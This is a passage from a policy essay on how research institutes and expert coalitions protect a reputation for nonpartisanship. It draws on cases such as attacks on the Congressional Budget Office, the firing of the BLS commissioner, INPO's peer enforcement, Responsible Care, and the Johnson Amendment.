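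In 2013 the organisers asked whether a federal minimum wage of $9 an hour would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. About a third of the members agreed and about a third disagreed. On another question, about nine in ten agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel economy standards for cars. A legislator can learn from the minimum wage result that economists do not know the answer, which no open letter would reveal.

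A letter lists only the people who agree with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4,500 economists vote Democratic and 1,000 vote Republican, and that 5% of each group sign a letter for their own party's candidate. The Democrat gets 225 signatures and the Republican 50. The gap reflects only how economists already vote, but a reader may conclude that economic evidence favours the Democrat. A panel also shows the people who disagree or are unsure, so readers can see restraint. Fleckinger and colleagues found that a shared reputation encourages good conduct when restraint is visible.

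The design depends on the organisers' choice of members and questions. A panel that asks mainly about one party's weakest policies will produce lopsided answers that look like a verdict on the party. In 2013 the economists Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl checked whether the Chicago panel's members split into ideological camps. They found little sign of such a split, and they found near-consensus on questions that had a large body of research.

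Also in 2013, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales put some of the panel's questions to a sample of ordinary Americans. The public's rates of agreement differed from the economists' by 35 percentage points on average, and the gap was widest where the economists agreed most. Fewer than a quarter of the public accepted the statement about carbon taxes. Telling people what the economists thought hardly changed their answers. Publishing every answer may protect economists from accusations of hiding disagreement, but it does not make people believe them.

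### What economists sign as individuals

These rules don't stop economists from taking sides, and hundreds do in presidential elections. A week before the 2016 election, 370 economists, including eight Nobel laureates, published a letter urging Americans not to vote for Donald Trump. About 300 others had signed a letter against Hillary Clinton's economic programme earlier in the campaign. In September 2020, 13 Nobel laureates endorsed Joe Biden's economic policies, and in October 2024, 23 laureates judged Kamala Harris's plans better than Trump's.

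The signatories were a small part of the profession. Bernstein put the Association's membership, including subscribers, at a little over 22,000 in 2008. The 370 who opposed Trump would be under 2% of that, though they were not necessarily members. The Association took no side in any of these elections. Its rule kept its name off the letters but could not stop newspapers from writing that "economists" had rejected a candidate.

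Trump won in 2016 and 2024, but nobody knows how those elections would have gone without the letters. The closest evidence is Zhang's experiment, in which *Nature*'s endorsement changed neither side's view of the candidates and lowered trust among Trump supporters. The economists' letters could have had different effects. Voters may see 23 Nobel laureates in economics as more expert on inflation than a journal's editors, which would make the laureates' letter more persuasive. And readers who learn that there were letters on both sides in 2016 may decide that economists are merely divided, which would hurt the profession less than a one-sided verdict.

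Evidence on trust is also thin. Pollsters ask about economists much less often than about scientists or the CDC, so there is no comparable record of trust by party from before and after the letters. If the public reacted to the letters as participants did in the experiments by Alabrese and colleagues and by Zhang, the signatories lost some credibility and their colleagues lost some too.

On 17 January 2019 The Wall Street Journal published the Economists' Statement on Carbon Dividends, a letter that recommended a rising carbon tax with all the revenue returned to Americans in equal payments. Its first signatories included 27 Nobel laureates, all four living former chairs of the Federal Reserve and 15 former chairs of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, who had served presidents of both parties. More than 3,500 economists eventually signed.

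This was policy advocacy, but nobody could have guessed from the list of signatories which party it was meant to help. It did not produce a cross-party majority for a new tax. When Congress passed a major climate law in 2022, Democrats relied on subsidies and no Republican voted for it. The signatories' reputations seem to have suffered very little, as Kotcher's work on advocacy would predict, although nobody measured the effect in this case.

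### Attacks on the budget office

The Congressional Budget Office makes no policy recommendations, but it still draws criticism. One of its estimates can determine whether a bill passes, so the sponsors of an expensive bill have good reason to attack the people who estimated its cost.

| Year | The office's estimate | Who objected |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Democrats' health bills would not slow the growth of federal health spending | Democrats in Congress |
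| 2014 | A minimum wage of $10.10 would cost about 500,000 jobs | The Obama White House |
| 2017 | The House Republicans' health bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026 | The Trump administration and House Republicans |
| 2025 | The Republican tax and spending bill would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years | The Trump White House |

In two of these cases the complaint came from the party that had chosen the director. Democratic leaders appointed Douglas Elmendorf in January 2009 and heard his unfavorable assessment of their health bills that July. Republican leaders appointed Keith Hall in 2015 and got the estimate of 24 million two years later. This is better evidence of independence than any clause in the Act, because a director who wanted to please would have started with the people who appointed him.

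Critics have sometimes been right that the office's forecasts were wrong. It expected roughly twice as many people to buy insurance through the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces as actually did, and Republicans cited the error in 2017. A rule against recommendations doesn't prevent such errors, but publishing the forecasting record helps protect the office's reputation because outsiders can check whether the errors favour one party.

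The attack in 2025 was more personal. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said that no one on the office's staff had given money to a Republican since 2000, while many had given to Democrats. Donations aren't evidence of whether an estimate is correct, but these let the White House talk about something other than the $3.4 trillion figure. Rules that limit staff's political activity but omit donations miss the activity that opponents can count most easily.

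Congress has treated the Congressional Budget Office better than its members' speeches would suggest. In July 2017, when Republicans controlled the House, more than 300 members voted against an amendment to abolish 89 of the office's jobs. A similar pattern followed the dispute of 2025. Swagel testified at an oversight hearing on 18 November that year, and *Answers to Questions for the Record Following a Hearing on Oversight* (Congressional Budget Office, 2026) lists eight representatives who sent written questions afterwards, all of them Republicans. According to the House Budget Committee (2025), Swagel was also asked at the hearing what it would take for the office to produce three full budget forecasts a year, which suggests that at least some members value the forecasts. He replied that work on the tax bill had crowded out the extra ones.

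A Republican Congress also raised the Congressional Budget Office's funding by nearly 7%, from about $70 million to about $74.8 million, within a year of the White House calling it partisan. Those figures come from Swagel's budget requests. In 2025 he asked for $75.8 million, an increase of $5.8 million. A year later, in *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*, he asked for $76.3 million, an increase of $1.5 million. In July 2026 Political Wire's *House Republicans to Huddle with CBO Chief* quoted a Politico report that a large group of House Republicans would meet Swagel while they argued over how to pay for another party-line bill.

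Legislators can need an institution without trusting it. The budget process requires official estimates, and a party that abolished the office would have no referee the next time it was in opposition. The office's rules have kept both parties using it, as its founders wanted, but they have not stopped either party's leaders from telling voters that its numbers are political.

### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

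The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the monthly unemployment and inflation figures, makes no recommendations either and does not even estimate the effects of bills. On 1 August 2025 it reported weak job growth for July and cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Without offering evidence, President Trump accused its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, of manipulating the numbers and fired her the same day. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the firing groundless.

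The president could do this because the law gives the commissioner a four-year term "unless sooner removed". Custom provided the rest of the protection. Trump's first choice as successor, E.J. Antoni, was a conservative economist who had criticised the Bureau, and Trump withdrew the nomination after strong objections from some Republicans. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports that the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, who had worked at the Bureau since 2015, on 7 August 2026. The vote was 51–47, compared with 86–8 for McEntarfer in 2024. The comparison exaggerates the change, since senators voted on Matsumoto and dozens of other nominees together.

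The Bureau's numbers seem to have remained reliable. Mutikani found no evidence of manipulation, and the Bureau kept publishing bad news, including job losses in some months. A few hours before Matsumoto's confirmation, it released the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing. Matsumoto promised senators that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that the Bureau would announce it in advance with the supporting research. Erica Groshen, who ran the Bureau from 2013 to 2017, welcomed a commissioner without "a history of publications that are political".

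The Bureau still came out weaker. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, after layoffs and resignations in 2025. It had reduced the sample behind the Consumer Price Index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. Some of the damage was unrelated to the dismissal. Both parties had underfunded the Bureau for years, and it has no unemployment rate for October 2025 because of a 43-day government shutdown. But users cannot easily tell whether a figure is poor because of missing staff or political pressure. Groshen also fears that the administration will move the people who compile the statistics into a new job category that makes them easier to fire.

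### Who chooses the head

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has stronger protection on paper. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a 15-year term and cannot be fired by the president. The office has repeatedly found that the Trump administration broke the law by withholding money that Congress had approved, and members of both parties have urged it to sue.

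| Body | Who chooses the head | Term | Who can remove the head early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | House and Senate leaders | 4 years | Either chamber |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | The president, with the Senate's consent | 4 years | The president |
| Government Accountability Office | The president, with the Senate's consent, after a congressional commission suggests names | 15 years | Congress, by impeachment or a joint resolution |

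A long term protects whoever holds the post, so the choice of that person matters more. The previous search by a congressional commission took over a year. Heckman (2026), in *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*, reports that in November 2026, after Republicans lost the midterm elections, members of the commission had 24 hours to find candidates, in a process that senior Democrats called a "sham". On 16 November Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, whose spending decisions the Accountability Office investigates. Rosenberg (2026), in *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*, notes that Ueland would be the official with the power to sue the administration. Ueland is an experienced budget expert and might prove independent, as Elmendorf and Hall did, but Democrats have little reason to assume so because they had no real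 part in the choice.

Swagel's term as director of the Congressional Budget Office ends on 3 January 2027, the day the new Congress begins, though past directors have stayed on until a successor arrived. Democratic leaders could then appoint a director without any Republican's agreement. But they have a reason to seek that agreement if they want Republicans to believe the next estimate of a Democratic bill.

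A coalition that sets up a shared research institute can write the joint veto into its charter rather than rely on divided government to provide it. Both political sides on the board would have to approve the director, and neither could dismiss the director alone. The institute could publish estimates and dissenting answers without recommendations, and its member organisations could then argue from them under their own names. The charter should also cover staff donations to candidates, because hostile press secretaries will look them up.

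## Enforce the norm on members

A charter binds only the institute that adopts it, so the institute's allies, its former staff and the campaign group that signs the same letters can still do something partisan that opponents will quote. Norm enforcement is anything a group does to make its members follow its rule, from a disapproving phone call to expulsion. How well it works depends on what members could lose and whether they believe the group will act.

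### When a penalty deters

A member tempted by a partisan act weighs a gain, such as donations, attention or a winning candidate's gratitude, against the risk of punishment. Let G be the gain, F the size of the penalty and q the chance that someone applies it. The penalty deters if

q × F > G

Suppose an endorsement would bring an advocacy group $100,000 in donations, and a foundation threatens to withhold a $300,000 grant from any group that endorses. The threat deters the group only if it thinks the foundation is more than one-third likely to carry it out. If the foundation has overlooked every earlier breach, the group may put the chance at 10%. The expected loss is then $30,000, so the threat fails even though the grant is three times as large as the donations.

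The chance q depends on whether anyone notices the act and whether the group then responds. Everyone notices an endorsement, and the only doubt is whether the group will respond, so a coalition worried about endorsements gains little from watching its members more closely. Staff donations are harder to notice because someone has to look them up in federal records, and private advice to a campaign may never come to light.

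An endorser in a coalition of fifty bears only about a tenth of the harm, by an estimate from Zhang's data. A penalty that made it bear the rest would have to be roughly ten times its own loss, which few coalitions could impose. Penalties also don't reliably deter people who act from conviction, since they may accept the loss of a grant and even win supporters by being punished.

In *Sustaining Group Reputation*, the economists Erik Kimbrough and Jared Rubin had volunteers play a trust game in a laboratory to separate the effect of information from the effect of punishment. One player decided whether to trust another with money, and the other could honour that trust or take advantage of it. Players changed partners at random and knew only which group a partner belonged to, so anyone who cheated made strangers warier of the whole group. In some versions players shared information about how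 group members had behaved, and in some they could punish members of their own group.

In the game, shared information increased the effect of a group's past behaviour on the gains from later exchanges, which were larger after good behaviour and smaller after bad. A coalition that only publicises its members' conduct may therefore reinforce a bad reputation as easily as a good one. The threat of punishment within the group was enough by itself to discourage cheating. But everyone in the game could recognise cheating, whereas members of a coalition often disagree about whether an endorsement was wrong.

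### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

After the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, a presidential commission told the American nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. That December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

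Every two years INPO sends a team of about 20 people to inspect each nuclear site. A third of them work for INPO permanently, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. INPO then grades the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives of the 26 utilities in a private room and tells them every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot, and a plant with a 5 shuts down. At the dinner for all the conference guests, INPO names only the plants with the top grade.

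Operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. They insure their plants through a mutual company that charges less for sites with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably risk its coverage. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), if a member is unresponsive, INPO's chief executive first approaches the member's chief executive, then if necessary its board, and can finally suspend its membership. By 2007 INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

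Members had good reason to believe the threat. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. The federal regulator ordered the plant to shut down, and a panel that INPO convened condemned the utility's plan for restarting it. In 1988, several of the company's top executives lost their jobs.

Plants that produced 63% of their maximum output in the early 1980s were producing more than 91% by 2007, and the typical number of emergency shutdowns fell from six a year to none. These figures can't show how much INPO contributed, because every operator joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison, and federal oversight continued throughout. The Union of Concerned Scientists has also questioned whether an industry-funded body can judge the industry impartially.

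INPO protects its credibility by staying out of public campaigns and legislative lobbying for nuclear power. Its chief executive, Jim Ellis, told the oil spill commission that it "cannot act as an advocate" for the industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. A coalition's enforcer also needs to stay out of campaigns, or members will suspect that its rulings serve a cause.

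### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

Chemical companies faced a similar problem after the Bhopal disaster. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 by requiring all its members to adopt a programme called Responsible Care, with ten principles and more than 100 recommended management practices. Firms assessed their own progress and did not need outside verification. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel firms that ignored the programme but had expelled none by 2000.

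King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical firms up to 1996. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some estimates they improved more slowly. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to belong, and the programme gave them a good reputation without making them cut emissions faster.

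In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that King and Lenox had poor data on plants' output and that their best correction for differences between firms relied on the few that joined or left. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran a larger test, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, with a better correction for which firms chose to join. They also found no reduction in pollution relative to output, which they measured by number of employees. In some of their estimates, members' toxic air pollution rose by 7–9% relative to that of comparable plants.

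To enforce its norm, the association required members to get third-party certification from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) reports no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. One possible reason is that members did not expect to be penalized for what certifiers found. Another is that certifiers look mainly at management procedures, which a firm can improve on paper.

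King and Lenox attribute INPO's success partly to the federal regulator behind it, which could act on its findings, and partly to the small number of companies involved. They suggest that effective sanctions may have to come from well-informed outsiders, but caution against drawing general conclusions from one programme.

### How far this applies to political speech

Like a reactor accident, one member's partisan act harms the other members, and it is much easier to detect than a badly run control room. Other differences make enforcement harder. The company that has a meltdown suffers most from it, whereas an endorsement may benefit the endorser. A nuclear operator also needs a licence and insurance, while anybody with a phone can endorse a candidate. Most coalitions are therefore more like the chemical association, with its 180 or so firms and no strong regulator to back up its rules, than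 like the 26 nuclear utilities.

A coalition could still copy the closed meeting. Once a year, the heads of its member organisations could review a list of every member's endorsements, staff donations by party and meetings with officials from both parties. Outliers would have to explain themselves to people whose opinion they value, and members who had worked with both parties would get credit for it. If the list leaked, though, opponents could use it against the coalition.

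### The means a coalition can use

| Means | Who can apply it | What it can detect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry conditions | A group that controls its membership | An applicant's past conduct | Excludes useful allies |
| Employment rules | Employers | Current staff's public acts and recorded donations | Resentment, lost recruits, legal disputes |
| Peer disapproval | Any colleague | Whatever colleagues hear about | Strained relationships |
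| Sanctions that rise with repetition | A group with a written rule and a record of breaches | Repeated public breaches | The first breach goes almost unpunished |
| Funders' conditions | Foundations and donors | What grantees publish or report | Members depend more on the funder |
| Expulsion | A group with formal membership | Breaches that it can prove to other members | Publicity, and no further influence over the member |
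| Legal penalties | Tax authorities, other agencies and courts | Acts that the law defines, mostly about candidates | Delay, and dependence on the government of the day |
| Dissociation | Anyone who can speak for the group | Any act that is already public | More people hear of the act |

The best evidence for strict entry conditions and expulsion comes from nineteenth-century banking. A run on one bank could start runs on sound ones, because depositors could not tell which banks were safe. Yue and Ingram describe how the New York Clearing House Association, founded in 1853, dealt with this. A committee screened applicants, and most members had to approve them. Members reported their finances every week, and the association could audit their books at any time. It could also suspend or expel banks that refused to share the burden in a crisis.

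Membership cut a bank's risk of failure by 56%, after adjusting for which banks chose to join. Some of that reduction came from the emergency loans members could get in a panic. The loans also made expulsion a serious threat. A coalition whose members get little except a logo on a letter has nothing comparable to take away. In the panic of 1907, the association refused to help the trust companies, which it had kept out, and their trouble deepened the crisis for everybody. An expelled campaign group can likewise keep harming the coalition, since voters may still connect it with the cause.

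Strict rules can also drive away the most capable members. In the main model of Fleckinger and colleagues, the most capable producers do better by leaving a group with a shared reputation, and the group then falls apart. One of their remedies is a joining fee that the group later pays back to members as bonuses. A coalition could similarly collect a deposit from each member and return it after an election to those who had kept the rule. Because the coalition would already hold the money, members would have less reason to doubt that it would apply the penalty.

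The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made the case for sanctions that rise with repetition after studying fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists the features these systems shared, including penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* and found her principles well supported.

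De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021), in *Taking sanctioning seriously*, are less convinced of this principle. They analysed the written rules of 24 Dutch, English and Spanish commons. Commoners who could govern themselves used fewer sanctions, and they kept rising penalties mainly for immediate threats to the resource. Punishing people took time, damaged goodwill and sometimes meant going to court. All 24 commons had histories of at least 180 years, so the study can't show whether commons that collapsed had punished less. It also leaves out informal punishments, such as shunning, which left no written record.

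A coalition should set penalties mainly by the type of act, because a neutral member's first endorsement is probably its most harmful one. A careless post could lead to a private call, but an endorsement could lead to a public response even for a first offence. A gentle first penalty is better suited to a shared pasture, which recovers from one extra cow.

Funders can apply a serious penalty without a formal coalition, and the closest proven example is the nuclear insurer. American foundations already tell charities not to spend grants on campaigns, but a grantee that is not a charity can often campaign with other money. A stricter condition could cover everything the grantee does. Its weakness is that the funder must follow the rule too. A foundation whose founder pays for attack advertisements can hardly punish a grantee for an endorsement, and if it does, the grantee will suspect it was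 punished for its choice of candidate.

Legal penalties are slow. Days before the 1992 presidential election, a church near Binghamton, New York, paid for newspaper advertisements telling Christians not to vote for Bill Clinton. The IRS revoked the church's tax exemption in 1995, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2000. Enforcement also depends on who is in office. In 2019 the office that enforces the Hatch Act recommended that President Trump dismiss his adviser Kellyanne Conway for repeated violations, and he refused.

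### A former official and the Federal Reserve

In August 2019 President Trump was raising tariffs on Chinese goods and demanding lower interest rates. On 27 August William Dudley, who had been president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York until the previous year, argued in a Bloomberg Opinion column that the Federal Reserve should not rescue the economy from the trade war. He also wrote that Trump's re-election arguably threatened the economy and the Fed's independence, and that officials should consider how their decisions would affect the 2020 election.

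For the Federal Reserve, this was close to the worst thing a person associated with it could say. Trump had spent a year accusing the Fed of working against him, and now a man who had helped set interest rates for nine years seemed to recommend that it do so. The Fed could not dismiss or fine him because he had already left.

A Federal Reserve spokeswoman replied the same day that its decisions depended only on the goals Congress had set, stable prices and maximum employment, and that "political considerations play absolutely no role". She did not argue with Dudley about tariffs or Trump, which would have drawn the institution into the dispute. Former colleagues and other economists also criticised him. Lawrence Summers, Treasury secretary under Clinton, called the column irresponsible, and criticism from a prominent Democrat was harder to dismiss as loyalty to Trump. A week later Dudley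 published a second column denying that he wanted the Federal Reserve to set policy to influence an election.

The rate cuts that followed the reply were probably more persuasive than the reply itself. The Federal Reserve had cut interest rates in July, and it cut them again in September and October, which showed that it had not followed the column's advice. The cuts do not prove that politics played no part, since Trump had demanded them and some critics thought the Federal Reserve had given in to him. No experiment measured how the column or the reply affected trust.

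### An editor and *Scientific American*

Laura Helmuth became editor-in-chief of *Scientific American* in 2020. That year the magazine endorsed Joe Biden, the first presidential candidate it had endorsed in its 175 years, and in 2024 it endorsed Kamala Harris. On the night of the 2024 election, Helmuth posted several profane messages on the social network Bluesky, in which she called some of Trump's supporters fascists. Screenshots spread quickly among conservatives. She deleted the posts, apologised, and said they did not represent the magazine or her colleagues. Nine days after the election, she announced that she was leaving. The magazine's president, Kimberly Lau, said the decision was Helmuth's own.

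An employer can respond much faster than a tax authority or a trade association. But because the magazine described the departure as voluntary, outsiders could not tell whether it had enforced a rule. Other staff learned that insulting voters was dangerous but could not infer that partisan acts were forbidden, since the magazine's endorsement two months earlier was a larger partisan act. The editor's departure over her language gave Republicans who resented the endorsement no reason to trust the magazine more.

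Clear rules would have been fairer to Helmuth as well. Some news organisations have them, including *The New York Times*, which forbids its journalists to give money to candidates. Such rules have not made Republicans trust the newspaper, but they leave critics with one less easy argument. Employers also have to check the law, because states such as California and New York limit their power to punish staff for off-duty political activity.

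### Whether disowning a member restores trust

Dissociation is a public statement that a member's act does not represent the group. Zhang did not test whether such a statement from other scientists would have reduced the harm to them. The closest evidence comes from marketing. In 2006 Michelle Roehm and Alice Tybout published experiments on how a scandal at one brand affects its competitors. A competitor's denial helped when the scandal had already made people suspect that competitor, but backfired when it had not, apparently because the denial itself raised the suspicion.

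Research on stereotypes suggests why a disclaimer might work. In 1995 the psychologists Ziva Kunda and Kathryn Oleson told people about a lawyer who did not fit their stereotype of lawyers. Participants who also read an irrelevant detail, such as the size of the lawyer's firm, treated the lawyer as an exception and kept their general view. A statement that an endorser acted alone could give trusting people a similar excuse to keep trusting the group. But people who already distrust scientists can use the same reasoning to decide that the scientists who issued the disclaimer are the exception.

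A disclaimer also tells more people what the member did. If it halves the trust each listener loses in the other members but more than doubles the number of people who hear of the act, the group loses more trust than if it had said nothing. A coalition should therefore send the disclaimer first to people who already know, such as the reporter who asks for comment or the legislator whose opponent the member endorsed. A press release makes sense only when the act is already national news.

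A coalition could test in advance whether a disclaimer repairs the damage that one member's endorsement does to trust in the others. It would randomly assign the other party's supporters to see the endorsement, the endorsement with a disclaimer, or a neutral story, then ask how much they trust the other members. If the endorsement lowers that trust by 0.16 standard deviations, as it did for scientists' impartiality in Zhang's experiment, each group needs about 600 people for an 80% chance of detecting a disclaimer that repairs all the damage, and about 2,400 for one that repairs half.

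### What enforcement cannot do

Most coalitions have no membership list, so they cannot expel anyone. Peer disapproval, funders' conditions and dissociation still work, but disapproval depends on personal ties, and funders' conditions affect only those who take the money.

Enforcement can look partisan even when it is fair. If a coalition had 40 members who lean Democratic and 10 who lean Republican, and each had a 5% chance of a breach in a year, an even-handed committee would punish four Democrats for every Republican on average. Many members would call that bias, but if the committee went easier on Democrats, Republicans outside the coalition would have a better reason to call it biased. It helps to set penalties before any case arises, have members who lean each way decide cases together, and publish how many cases of each kind they decided.

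Penalties also silence people the rule was never meant to restrict. A researcher who is unsure whether criticizing a governor's bill counts as partisan can stay safe by saying nothing. The public then loses a competent opinion, and no one notices because the article was never written. This is a reason to forbid only a few, easily identified acts and to tell members explicitly what they may still say.

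Even successful enforcement won't prevent every breach. If a coalition of fifty halves each member's yearly chance of a breach from 5% to 2.5%, the chance of at least one in a year falls only from 92% to 72%, and a breach remains almost certain over a four-year presidential term. Enforcement is still worthwhile because the expected number of breaches falls from 2.5 a year to 1.25. If the coalition also halves the damage that each breach does to other members, the expected damage to them falls by three-quarters. To limit that damage, the coalition can decide well before an election who will speak for the group after a breach and what they will say, using a statement that works whichever party's candidate a member endorses.

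## Keep electoral work apart or balance it between parties

If a coalition cannot stop its members from taking part in elections, it can ask them to campaign through a separate organisation, in the hope that voters and legislators will blame that organisation and not the researchers. Or it can ask them to support candidates of both parties, so that neither party sees the coalition as an enemy.

### Charities, social welfare groups and super PACs

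In the United States, a 501(c)(3) organisation, named after a section of the tax code, is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Most private universities and research institutes take this form. According to the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, the ban on campaigning by these charities covers both donations and statements made on the organisation's behalf.

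*Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) describes a formula that most charities can choose to set their lobbying limit. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 they spend in a year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a total cap of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year could put $250,000 of it into lobbying.

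A 501(c)(4) organisation, or social welfare group, may lobby without limit. Schadler and Ratliff (2024) explain in *The Connection*, a guide for nonprofits, that it may also endorse candidates and pay for advertisements, as long as campaigning remains a secondary activity. Many lawyers take "secondary" to mean less than half of the group's spending, but Chung notes that a federal appeals court applied a possibly stricter test in 2024.

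Super PACs exist to influence elections. After two court rulings in 2010, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates federal campaign money, concluded that people, companies and unions could give them unlimited amounts. The ban on super PACs coordinating with candidates has since weakened. Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025), a report critical of the FEC, describes an FEC opinion that lets candidates coordinate with super PACs on paid canvassing.

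| | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Social welfare group, 501(c)(4) | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting or opposing candidates | Forbidden | Allowed as a secondary activity | Its main purpose |
| Lobbying | Limited | Unlimited | Not its purpose |
| Tax deduction for donors | Yes | No | No |
| Public record of donors | Generally none | Generally none | Yes |

The last row has a loophole. A social welfare group can give money to a super PAC, which then reports the group's name but not necessarily the group's donors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*.

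### The charity rule in 2025 and 2026

The Johnson Amendment, which bans charities from campaigning, dates from 1954 and is named after Lyndon Johnson, who proposed it as a senator. In August 2024 two churches and two religious nonprofits sued to overturn it. The government defended the rule at first, but in July 2025, under President Trump, it proposed a settlement that would have let the two churches talk to their congregations about candidates during services.

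A federal judge in Texas dismissed the case on 31 March 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026), he found that federal law barred him from approving the settlement because it would restrain the collection of taxes. He did not decide whether the ban violates free speech. *Battle over Johnson Amendment continues in court* (Brumley, 2026) reports that both sides appealed and that the appeals court had not ruled by 1 October.

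The Treasury Department's *Treasury and IRS to Provide Guidance to Religious Organizations* (2026) promised new standards only for houses of worship, so the law has not changed for a research institute. The National Law Review's *Religious Organizations and Political Activity* (2026) advised churches that the existing rule still applied to the November election.

The government rarely enforces the Johnson Amendment. Hamill (2026) writes in *Who Has Standing to Challenge the Johnson Amendment?* that the IRS is not litigating such cases. Even before the lawsuit, it investigated only 205 charities for campaigning in the eight fiscal years from 2010 to 2017, or about 26 a year out of more than a million. Outsiders cannot check how often it acts now because privacy law forbids the IRS to disclose audits of named charities, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS Opens Door for Churches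 to Endorse Political Candidates*.

The penalties are heavier on paper than in practice. A charity that spent $50,000 on an advertisement for a candidate would owe a tax of $5,000, and another $50,000 if it failed to recover the money and put safeguards in place. It could also lose its tax exemption. But the IRS seldom checks, and opponents know this, so a coalition can't cite tax law as proof that its charities stay out of elections.

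### What a real separation requires

A charity that wants to influence elections usually sets up a social welfare group, which may then set up a super PAC. Lawyers check that the charity does not pay for the other groups' campaigning, since charities are banned from campaigning in elections. *Summary of Issues for Affiliated Organizations*, a checklist for lawyers, calls for separate boards, bank accounts and tax returns, and for a fair market price whenever one organisation uses another's assets.

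| | What the organisations should do | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Use clearly different ones | Everything |
| Boards | Meet and decide separately | Directors' names, on annual tax returns |
| Staff | Record hours and charge each organisation its share | Job titles and biographies, but not the hours |
| Money | Keep charitable funds out of campaigns | Super PAC donors and the charity's own grants, but usually not its donors |
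| Data | Charge market rates for mailing lists | Almost nothing |

Timesheets and invoices matter most to a tax inspector, but outsiders can hardly see them. Outsiders can see names and directors, and the law is lenient about related groups sharing these. In the checklist's example, a charity called Good Works Education Project creates a Good Works Action Fund, which creates a Good Works PAC. The IRS has suggested that such names are acceptable, but the checklist warns that reporters will sometimes attribute the Action Fund's endorsement to the charity.

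The rules for individuals leave a similar gap. Chung explains that a charity's director may endorse a candidate as a private individual and be identified by employer, as long as nothing suggests the charity agrees. A newspaper will print the director's title even when the endorsement is personal.

A coalition therefore needs a stricter test than the tax authorities do. A separation is real if the people who direct the research have no say over which candidates get money, and if a reporter searching public records for an afternoon would find no shared name, director or main donor. Most affiliated groups would fail, since the charity's leaders created the campaign arm to control it. A research institute that passes has no influence over the campaign group, so it cannot stop the group from running a damaging advertisement.

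### Whether voters notice the separation

Voters sometimes fail to connect legally separate organisations. In *Attacks without Consequence?* (2015), the political scientists Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people the same attack advertisement with different sponsors. Voters usually punish a candidate for attacking an opponent, but they did so less when a party had paid for the advertisement, and least when an outside group had. Dowling and Wichowsky concluded that many people did not link the candidate to the group's advertisement. Deborah Jordan Brooks and Michael Murov had found in 2012 that attacks by unknown groups helped the favoured candidate more than the candidate's own attacks did, for the same reason.

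This protection depends on people not knowing how the organisations are linked, so it is weakest with those a coalition most wants to reach, such as legislators, whose staff can look up who funds whom. Comer's complaint about the chair of the National Academies' climate panel rested on links between legally separate organisations.

Even complete legal separation does not stop one group's endorsement from reducing trust in another. *Nature* belongs to a commercial publisher that employs almost none of the scientists in the United States, yet its endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in those scientists. Readers associated the journal with the scientific profession and had no reason to think about the publisher's corporate structure. A separate campaign group may still be worth having, because fewer people will hear about an endorsement from an obscure committee than one from a famous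 institute.

### The Climate Solutions Caucus

Balancing means giving visible support to both parties. Two Florida congressmen, Republican Carlos Curbelo and Democrat Ted Deutch, founded the House Climate Solutions Caucus in 2016 with help from the Citizens' Climate Lobby, a group that campaigns for a carbon tax. Members could join only in pairs, one from each party. Before the November 2018 election the caucus had 90 members, 45 from each party.

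About 24 of the 45 Republicans returned to the House in 2019, while most of the Democrats came back. Curbelo and some of the other Republicans had lost, and the rest had retired or run for another office. If the caucus had kept strictly to pairs of one Republican and one Democrat, it could have had no more than about 48 members, down by almost half from before the election.

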